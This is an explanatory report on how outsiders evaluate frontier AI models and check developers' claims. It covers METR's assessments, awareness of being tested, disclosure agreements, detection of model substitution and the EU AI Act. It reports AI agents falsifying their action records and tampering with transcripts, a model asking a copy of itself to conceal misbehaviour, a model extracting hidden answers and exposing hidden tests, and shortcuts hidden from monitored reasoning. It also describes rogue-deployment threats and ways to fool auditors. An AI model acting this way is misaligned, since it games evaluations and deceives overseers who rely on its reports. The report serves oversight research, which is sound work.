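METR expected GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to recognise METR's tasks as tests fairly easily, so it looked for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. OpenAI gave it a separate connection that showed the model's reasoning traces, though without an agreement not to retain the data. METR examined 81 transcripts. An automated monitor checked 51 of them and flagged seven, all false alarms, and people read the other 30. In an earlier test, the same monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of reasoning about deliberate underperformance.

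Finding no sign of deliberate underperformance in 81 transcripts still leaves a possible rate of up to about 3.6%, even if the reviewers missed nothing and the transcripts were typical of the runs that produced the score. But the larger uncertainty is whether a model that underperformed on purpose would have written about it. The lack of any mention in the traces counts as evidence only because of OpenAI's statement about training pressure.

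*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example of how that evidence can fail. During one training run, Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A simplified version of the reward explains why. Suppose a shortcut raises the model's score on a task by *g*, and the penalty *λ* applies whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut:

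- an honest attempt gains nothing extra
- a shortcut that the model writes about gains *g* − *λ*
- a shortcut that it does not write about gains *g*

The unmentioned shortcut pays best, so training favours it. The model need not have planned to deceive anyone.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts before the penalty and 1,000 after it. At Google's rates, someone reading the traces would have seen 888 before and 636 after, an apparent improvement of 28% with no change in what the model did. An auditor who knew only about the 61% fall could not tell how much of it was real. Knowing about the penalty would give the auditor a reason to check the model's actions instead of relying on the traces.

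Google's penalty was an accident, so a company could sincerely but wrongly tell an evaluator that it had put no pressure on the reasoning. Other developers have had related problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* says Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed that training had exposed the models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". Asking a developer how it checked that no reward or penalty reached the reasoning is therefore more useful than asking whether it trained on the reasoning.

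When developers avoid training on a model's reasoning, that reasoning can be very revealing. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its dataset were clearly interested in tampering with their own transcripts and discussed this openly in their reasoning. Some falsified the record of their actions. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to return "SPOOFTEST". The agents showed no interest in altering their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. METR is not sure why, but suggests as one possible explanation that OpenAI tries to avoid training on reasoning. An auditor with only the record of actions would have found it much harder to work out what the agents were doing.

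Even an unaltered trace shows only the reasoning that the model writes down. A developer that provides traces should therefore disclose how much reasoning its model can do without writing it down.

### Models that suspect a test

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw the model reason about the test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. A model may suspect a test without behaving differently because of it. But if a model suspected a test in 96% of trials and behaved better whenever it did, those trials would be uninformative about ordinary use. If an evaluator saw no misbehaviour in 1,000 trials, they could normally conclude with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.3%. If they could count only the 40 trials in which the model did not suspect a test, the limit would be about 7%.

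This is a practical concern because, in the o3 experiment described in the previous section, misbehaviour rose after researchers deleted speculation about being tested. Even a trace without such speculation would not show that the model was unaware of the test, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how much Anthropic's alignment tests could detect. It thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR also said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026)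 also lists as a limitation that awareness of testing may be more common than the company believes.

Developers can help by publishing how often a model mentions being tested, how its behaviour differs when it does, and whether its training included material resembling the tests. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders often cannot tell whether training made a model better behaved or only taught it to do well on alignment benchmarks. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

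### One test with three answers

In METR's June 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it submitted work containing code designed to expose the hidden tests.

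| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Discarding these attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that determine where the curve crosses 50%. The choice had mattered much less seven months earlier for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes when cheating was counted as success.

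METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The published summary omits those scores, so a reader cannot repeat the most important step of the argument.

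OpenAI had also given METR the model's raw reasoning, a version of the model without its usual safeguards, updated answers to a questionnaire, and information about internal incidents. In some of these incidents, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported these incidents, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. But this holds only if training has not taught the model to hide worse behaviour. METR said that a traditional evaluation before release cannot rule that out, and that it would become more worried if later models showed much *less* bad behaviour.

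METR has also come to rely less on its own tests of Anthropic's models and more on information from Anthropic. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. A small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported its view that the model was roughly on trend. By September, METR based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 primarily on what Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and supplemented this with a few tests of its own. As models become too capable for outsiders' tests to measure, assessments depend more on the developer's assurances.

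### What fuller disclosure has changed

A developer can also write out its whole argument that a model is safe and let an outsider examine it. Anthropic did this in 2025 with a report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. It shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could judge what the public would be missing. METR said its follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice an internal miscommunication about whether Anthropic's training methods might make reasoning harder to monitor.

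In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 40% would have given the same answer.

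Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold. Five had first given a higher answer, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR learned from correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that 15 of 16 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one had not answered.

METR wrote two versions of its review and recommends the original, which covers Anthropic's report as METR received it. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, takes into account corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. It drops only two of the original's criticisms, those of the miscounted answer and of the omission of the word "modest" from the description of the survey. Both versions conclude that the report's evidence was inadequate.

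In both versions, METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of use, there were no public reports of the model automating any key field of research. A newly released model has no such record of use, so gaps in the developer's argument matter more to a deployer choosing one.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how a public version can sound more certain than a private one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research significantly but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed it. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section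 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

That review was part of an 11-week assessment that included interviews with roughly 15 employees. More access did not remove the uncertainty. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

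Some questions about AI risk cannot be answered by querying a model alone. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust. An outsider could have learned something about the means by querying public models, but not about the opportunity, which depends on each company's security and monitoring.

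### Who decides what the evaluator may see and publish

All of this depends on the developers' cooperation and, to a large extent, their honesty. METR said it had not independently verified the assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and assumed they were true. The checklist would not have stopped OpenAI from misleading METR if it had wanted to. Unlike saying nothing, though, a false written answer leaves a record that could embarrass the company later.

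Developers have also had some control over what METR publishes. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said that it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked risk conclusions that depended on private information. Anthropic had the right to veto the reviews of its February report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it too. Anthropic redacted nothing in either case, but the right to veto still matters because readers would never see a review that a company had vetoed.

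No company could veto the final publication of the Frontier Risk Report, but each could redact private information, or withdraw without public notice before approving the use of that information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether another company took part and withdrew. METR also wrote that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR accepts no payment for these assessments, but it needs good relations with the companies to continue doing them.

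The Hugging Face investigation had narrower terms. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August 2026, though the original plan covered only the first two days. OpenAI set the investigation period, 26 June to 13 July, and added one of the seven questions, about whether the design of the test had contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, which METR had proposed to study through access to training data.

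The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either. They had over a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. It took them until their third visit to realize that "PHASEONE" in the messages was the name of an agent, usually one that had coordinated much of the work, and not a stage of a project. OpenAI could redact private information and limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning. METR stands by its findings, and they are much better evidence than OpenAI's account alone would have been. The findings describe what the agents did during a few days in July, and do not establish that OpenAI has fixed the cause.

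Terms have improved since then. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still cannot examine the missing evidence, but they know which conclusions depend on it.

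### What an ordinary deployer can ask for

A hospital needs fewer of these disclosures than METR does. If it tests the finished product on its own messages, with the settings it will use, it does not need to know whether a better tool could bring out more capability. It also has little use for a forecast of automated AI research. It must still know that the tested version is the one being sold. It needs more disclosure from the developer when it relies on someone else's test or wants to rule out hidden behaviour.

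The hospital will usually have to put its questions through the software company, which is the developer's customer. These are reasonable ones:

- Do you know of any bug that affected the published results, or any difference between the tested version and ours?
- Have you restricted or suppressed abilities that the product needs, such as judging symptoms?
- Which settings or tools substantially change performance on this kind of task?
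- Has any internal test on clinical messages given a worse result than the one you published?
- How did the testers treat cheating, and what would the score be under a different rule?
- Did any reward or penalty in training apply to the model's reasoning, and how did you check?

The last question matters only if someone plans to monitor the product by reading its reasoning traces, in which case the software company should also ask whether customers get raw or edited traces. The developer can answer all the questions without revealing the weights or the training recipe, and could answer most of them once for all its customers. The answers should be specific. "We know of no significant problems" is almost impossible to prove false, whereas a later document could contradict "No internal test of this version missed more than 5% of urgent messages." Cotra similarly complains that AI companies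 rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify.

A single hospital is very unlikely to get unredacted risk reports, interviews with the developer's staff, raw reasoning from unreleased models, or figures for the computing power used in training. It can read what an evaluator with that access has published, but should check the scope before relying on it. For example, METR's September 2026 summary for Claude Opus 5.5 draws on ten business days of access and five tasks. It concerns the model's effect on AI research and does not assess whether the model has any particular alignment properties. The summary appears in the model's system card, where a hurried buyer could mistake it for a general statement that the model is safe.

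## How can claims be checked while the model stays with its developer?

A hospital can get satisfactory answers to all these questions and test the finished product carefully, yet be using a different model under the same name a month later. The model runs on machines owned by the developer or a cloud company, and the hospital sees only its outputs. The hospital's test results stay useful only while the same model produces those outputs.

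### What can change behind one name

A developer may train a model further or rewrite its standing instructions without telling customers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok ran on the social network X with altered instructions, because of rogue employees or a faulty update. A company may also switch to a *quantized* copy of the model, which stores each weight with fewer digits, is cheaper to run and gives slightly different answers. A new safeguard can block messages the tested version would have answered.

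Services can also route requests between several models. Anthropic did so openly when it passed biology questions from Fable 5 to an older model, but a company could do it secretly to save money, or by mistake. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their worst, yet went undetected for weeks.

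The risk is greater with unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared three of them with the official services. On the medical test MedQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own interface and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers also tried to identify the models from their answers to chosen questions. Of 24 endpoints (each a single model served by a single company), 11 failed this check and three more deviated substantially. Zhang and colleagues stress that such a check can support a suspicion of substitution but cannot prove it. A hospital is unlikely to buy from such a reseller knowingly, but it may not know where its software supplier buys access to a model.

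### Testing whether two interfaces serve the same model

Asking a model what it is does little to verify its identity. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models often named their family correctly but gave reliable technical details less than 5% of the time. A provider can also instruct a model to claim to be a different one. Comparing single answers doesn't work either, because honest providers' machines differ slightly. Even when the researchers removed deliberate randomness, no provider's outputs exactly matched those of the same model on the researchers' own machines.

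Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole collections of answers instead. Their test works as follows:

1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect ten answers to each from interface A and ten from interface B, with the same settings.
2. Measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character.
3. Calculate *D* = *S*(A, A) + *S*(B, B) − 2*S*(A, B), where *S*(A, B) is the average similarity between an answer from A and one from B, and the other two terms are averages within each interface.
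4. Shuffle the answers between A and B at random, recalculate *D*, and repeat this 1,000 times.
5. Report a difference if fewer than, say, 1% of the shuffles give a *D* as large as the real one.

If both interfaces serve the same model, an answer from A resembles one from B as much as it resembles another from A, so *D* is close to zero. Suppose answers match at 12 positions on average within each interface but at only 10 between them. *D* is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4, and the shuffles show how often chance would produce a value that large. The cut-off in the last step is the false-alarm rate. A hospital that ran the test every week with a 5% cut-off would get two or three false alarms a year even if the model never changed.

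In simulations, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting that someone had compressed a model or added a watermark (a hidden pattern that marks text as machine-written). It always detected a swap to a different model, except between some closely related models in Meta's Llama family, where it detected about three in four swaps.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven of them, or 35%, differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers tested, and all of Together AI's endpoints passed. However, the researchers shared no results with any provider before publication.

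A difference does not necessarily make a model worse. On programming problems, the size of the difference was only moderately related to the change in accuracy.

The test is much weaker if a provider substitutes only some of the answers. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a model's answers with those of a compressed copy, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, no more often than it raised false alarms. Honest providers also choose different temperatures and add their own standing instructions, and an auditor who allows for these differences is less likely to detect a substitution.

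*API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, separates the effect of a changed temperature from that of a substituted model. It uses the claimed model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. A different temperature makes the whole batch more or less surprising, so the method adjusts for that first. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising, which probably came from another model.

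On 26 endpoints that the researchers considered honest, the method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings. Two earlier tests, including Gao and colleagues', detected no 10% substitutions in the settings where the researchers compared them. However, in one setting the method never detected a 10% substitution by an older release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform.

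This method needs the weights, so it works only for openly available models. A hospital that uses Claude or GPT can instead compare answers from a reseller's interface with answers from the developer's, or today's answers with those it saved when it tested the product. The second comparison can show that the model has changed, but not that it was the advertised model to begin with.

### Monitoring a model over time

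Log-probabilities make monitoring much cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Almost any change to the model's weights alters these values, whatever the prompt. They also vary a little between requests, so the method averages them over several requests and compares the averages from two periods. In tests on small open models, it could detect a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

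The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in openly available models. They found none in 19 OpenAI endpoints. They could not confirm the changes, because two of the providers they contacted declined to give details and two did not reply. Nebius, one of the two that declined, said it makes changes regularly.

Hourly checks need a strict threshold, since a 5% false alarm rate would produce 438 a year. The researchers therefore reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so they may have missed smaller changes.

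Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned log-probabilities, and the largest developers have restricted them further since. The 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues describes a substitute that needs only text. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. If their logits differ by Δ, the ratio of their probabilities is

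*p*₁/*p*₂ = exp(Δ/*T*)

At a temperature *T* of 1, a change in Δ from 0 to 0.02 moves the first token's probability from 50% to 50.5%, which is too small a change to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, the same change in Δ moves it from 50% to 88%. To find such prompts, the researchers send many random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. Later they send these prompts again and check whether the mix of answers has changed. They tried the method on 131 endpoints, and it costs about a thirtieth as much as the next-best text-only method.

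Neither kind of monitoring shows what changed or whether the change matters to patients. A new graphics chip can set off an alarm, and so can a new model. The hospital can use a cheap monitor to decide when to repeat its expensive test with physicians' labels. It should also repeat that test periodically even when there is no alarm, because a change in how the model handles long messages may not affect the first token after "x".

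### When the auditor gets special answers

A provider that recognises an auditor can give the auditor better answers than it gives customers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements, which regulators in Japan used to look for scams. Meta found out which keywords and celebrity names the regulators searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the scam advertisements that came up. As a result, the regulators saw fewer scams than Meta's general filtering would have left in the library.

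Very few false answers may be enough. If a model's gap between two groups is *d*, the permitted gap is *ε*, and the smaller group in the audit has *n* people, the provider has to change at least

*m* = (*d* − *ε*) × *n*

answers to pass. Suppose a tool flags 30% of men's messages and 22% of women's, the limit is 5 percentage points, and the auditor sends 200 messages from each group. The provider can pass by changing (0.08 − 0.05) × 200 = 6 of the 400 answers. Goyal and colleagues' detectors, which had only the model's decisions to work with, could not tell false answers from real ones.

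The auditor can include check queries for which it already knows the model's real answer, for example because it sent them earlier from an ordinary customer account. If the provider cannot recognise them, 20 check queries have a 26% chance of catching at least one of the six changed answers. The auditor would need about 200 for a 95% chance.

An auditor can send the same prompts through the official audit channel and through an ordinary customer account, then use Gao and colleagues' test to see whether the answers differ. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider could spot specially built queries and send them to the genuine model, so the prompts must look like normal traffic. Testing at random times makes it harder for the provider to prepare. If a provider uses a cheaper model one day in five, an auditor who tests on 14 random days has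 about a 4% chance of missing every such day.

The auditor should also choose the data independently. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a company can select records that look representative and meet a fairness limit even though its full dataset violates that limit. This is harder to do when the sample is larger, or when the auditor has the right to see the full dataset or request more records. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proposes comparing the model's answers with what the auditor already knows about the cases. According to Godinot and colleagues, this works only if the provider doesn't know exactly what the auditor knows.

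Godinot and colleagues propose hiding from the provider which answers the auditor will use. The provider labels a large set of cases and sends the auditor a digest, a short string that prevents the provider from changing the labels later. The auditor then reads a small selection through *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method for looking up entries in a database without its owner learning which ones. With 5,000 men and 5,000 women in the set, the provider in the example would have to falsify at least 150 answers to bring the overall gap down to the limit. Even then, the gap in a random selection of 400 answers would exceed the limit about half the time, so the provider would have to falsify more to pass reliably. A provider could still label the whole set with a fairer model than the one its customers use, and the auditor could discover this only by testing the model through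 ordinary customer accounts.

All these methods assume an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers an auditor who secretly works with the company. It proposes that several auditors report over many rounds, so that the honest ones can check new reports against earlier ones.

The hospital has an advantage over outside auditors because it can use its real traffic as the test. If it picks a few dozen of last week's messages at random and asks a physician to label them, the provider cannot know beforehand which answers the physician will check.

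### Proving which model ran

If the developer cooperates, a customer can get stronger evidence than statistics provide. In *hardware attestation*, the model runs inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software and weights, a short string that changes if any digit of either changes. It then signs a statement containing the fingerprint with a key its manufacturer built in. The hospital checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one an auditor recorded during the audit.

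The hospital then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. Someone must also have inspected the software, since a program with a valid fingerprint could still forward some messages to another model. The fingerprint should therefore cover the filters, routing rules and standing instructions as well as the weights. For this reason, Cai and colleagues say attestation needs open-source software and a reliable way to publish the fingerprints.

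A *zero-knowledge proof* relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The developer publishes a commitment *C* to its weights *w*, a string that reveals nothing about them but that it cannot later match to different weights. For an input *x* and an output *y*, it then proves that

there is a *w* such that Commit(*w*) = *C* and *f*(*w*, *x*) = *y*

where *f* is the calculation the model performs. The hospital can check the proof without ever seeing *w*.

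| | Hardware attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What it proves | A genuine chip loaded software and weights with this fingerprint | The committed weights produced this output from this input |
| What it leaves open | Whether the chip is secure and the software does what it should | Whether other customers' answers, without proofs, came from the same model |
| Model size in published tests | 8 billion weights, on one Nvidia H100 chip (Cai and colleagues) | 13 billion weights (zkLLM, a system from 2024) |
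| Cost | 3% less output per second with 64 simultaneous requests, 15% less with one | Several minutes per proof, and about 200 kilobytes to send |

The sizes are not upper limits. Cai and colleagues chose a small model to measure the slowdown, and a larger one spread over many chips would need protection on every chip and on the connections between them. The figures for zkLLM come from a 2025 paper by Chauvin and colleagues, who thought such proofs required far too much computation for fast commercial services. Newer systems may be faster. Progress had already been quick: Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 method that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model.

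If a proof took five minutes, proving the answers to 1,000 patient messages a day would take 83 hours of computing per day. The developer could instead commit to all its answers for the month, then prove only the ones the hospital chooses. If 1% of the answers came from another model, 300 random checks would take 25 hours and have a 95% chance of including at least one of those answers, for which the developer could not produce a valid proof.

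A proof that the audited model labeled a message "routine" lets the hospital rely on the results of an earlier audit, provided that the audit was good and the auditor recorded the fingerprint or commitment of the model it tested. The proof does not show that the message was routine, and neither technique provides evidence that the model is safe.

### Supervised access to the internals

Auditors who need activations, gradients or fine-tuning can work on the developer's premises or through a restricted interface. Through the interface, an auditor might send a program that runs 5,000 prompts and trains a probe on one layer's activations. The program runs on the developer's machines, and only the probe's results leave. A limit on how much data can leave makes it hard to steal the model. For example, a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up about 200 gigabytes, so copying it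 out at 10 megabytes a day would take about 55 years.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025) preferred that evaluators work on the developer's premises but judged this infeasible at the time (*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*). A few auditors have since been able to do so, such as the METR researchers who spent six days at OpenAI. For remote work, Tlaie and Farrell recommend combining technical protection, such as secure enclaves, with confidentiality agreements and other contracts. They also propose that national authorities accredit evaluators.

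The most detailed proposal is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and lists seven risks of such access: theft of the model, reconstruction of the methods behind it, tampering, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that stays open after the work ends. Accidental exposure happened in 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

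Hurel and colleagues rate each risk as low, medium or high for each type of access. Permission to change the model's internals carries the most risk overall, and permission to read them carries a high risk of theft and accidental exposure. Queries are among the safest overall, but they carry a high risk that someone will learn to bypass the safeguards. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative because the ratings rest partly on expert judgment and some of the threats are still hypothetical. Google supported the project and, like other developers, has an interest in how strict access rules become.

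The proposed controls include enclaves from which nobody can export data, login details that expire automatically, security screening of auditors, and access only to what the task requires. Developers would be responsible for the technical controls, and both sides would be responsible for the contracts. Hurel and colleagues also suggest legal protection for research done in good faith. When they published in May 2026, no shared international standard covered these measures, and developers still decided on access case by case.

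They recommend that developers log and review auditors' sessions, which helps detect theft but conflicts with the methods for catching dishonest providers, because it shows the developer what the auditors are looking for. Meta used this kind of knowledge against the Japanese regulators. An independent body could hold the logs and release them only after the audit or if there were signs of theft. The auditors would also need proof that the model they examined is the one customers receive. Otherwise they would be relying on another assurance they cannot verify, as METR did with OpenAI. Attestation could provide that proof if the developer used it both in the audit environment and in the public service.

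## What must developers tell downstream parties by law?

METR needed OpenAI's and Anthropic's consent for its access, and most of the arrangements for supervised access would also depend on the developer's consent. A few laws give outsiders a right to certain facts even if the developer doesn't want to share them. Most of those rights belong to regulators or to companies that build products on a model, and a hospital that uses such a product is entitled to much less information.

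### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024 and amended in July 2026, has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, and for the finished products, called systems, that companies build from them. The Act treats a system as *high-risk* if it serves certain purposes, such as selecting job applicants.

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online edition of the amended text, lists what the developer of a general-purpose model must disclose. The developer must give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. It must also keep a fuller file and provide it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. It must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

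Annexes to the Act list the minimum contents of the two sets of documents. The European Commission's *Annex XII* covers the documents for companies building on the model, and Annex XI, which Prighter reproduces, covers those for the authorities.

| Information about the model | Companies building on it | Authorities, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable uses and licence | Yes | Yes |
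| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Type and origin of the data, and how the developer curated it | Yes | Yes, in more detail |
| Training methods and the reasons for design choices | Not listed | Yes |
| Computing power and energy used in training | Not listed | Yes |
| Results of evaluations | Not listed | Yes |

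The software company in the hospital example is therefore entitled to know the model's size and architecture, which would rarely change the hospital's decision. It has no listed right to error rates for different languages or groups of patients, although these could change the decision.

The list is only a minimum, however. Article 53 also requires the documentation to give companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and to enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII does not settle whether developers must therefore share test results. A company could reasonably argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without seeing some, and the developer could reply that the same sentence of Article 53 protects trade secrets and confidential business information.

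Developers are exempt from both sets of documents if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights, architecture and usage information public. They must still publish the training summary. The exemption does not cover models with *systemic risk*, the Act's category for the most capable models, whose developers have extra duties.

### What applies in December 2026

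The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left the documentation duties for general-purpose models in force.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Article 53, for models new to the EU market |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
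| 2 August 2027 | Article 53, for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The European Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order corrections. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies that build on a model can report a developer that breaks the rules through a dedicated channel (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026).

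The high-risk rules were late partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments only delayed those demands. Because of the delay, buyers do not yet have the fullest set of information rights in the Act.

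### The code of practice

The Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary. A developer can demonstrate compliance by following it or by other adequate means. Its transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, where the developer records the facts listed in both annexes. The form marks who should receive each one. Developers that sign the code also promise to answer companies' requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days. This promise is the most useful part of the code for the software company, which could include the question about error rates in such a request.

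The AI Office issued a compulsory template for the public summary in July 2025, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025). Developers must list their main data sources, including the most heavily used websites, but the completed summary, like other prose summaries, would rarely show whether particular test questions were in the data.

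Under the code's separate chapter on safety and security, developers of models with systemic risk should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues examined what this means in practice. For monitoring after release, the code calls for access to the versions of a model with the fewest safeguards, together with their reasoning traces. Safeguards can hide a dangerous ability by making the model refuse. At least 20 business days counts as appropriate for most evaluations under the code. Where relevant to the risk and method, evaluators should also receive the model's standing instructions, training data, test sets and past results.

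"Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose one level of access for each meaning, and each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | Level 1, best practice | Level 2, state of the art | Level 3, more innovative |
|---|---|---|---|
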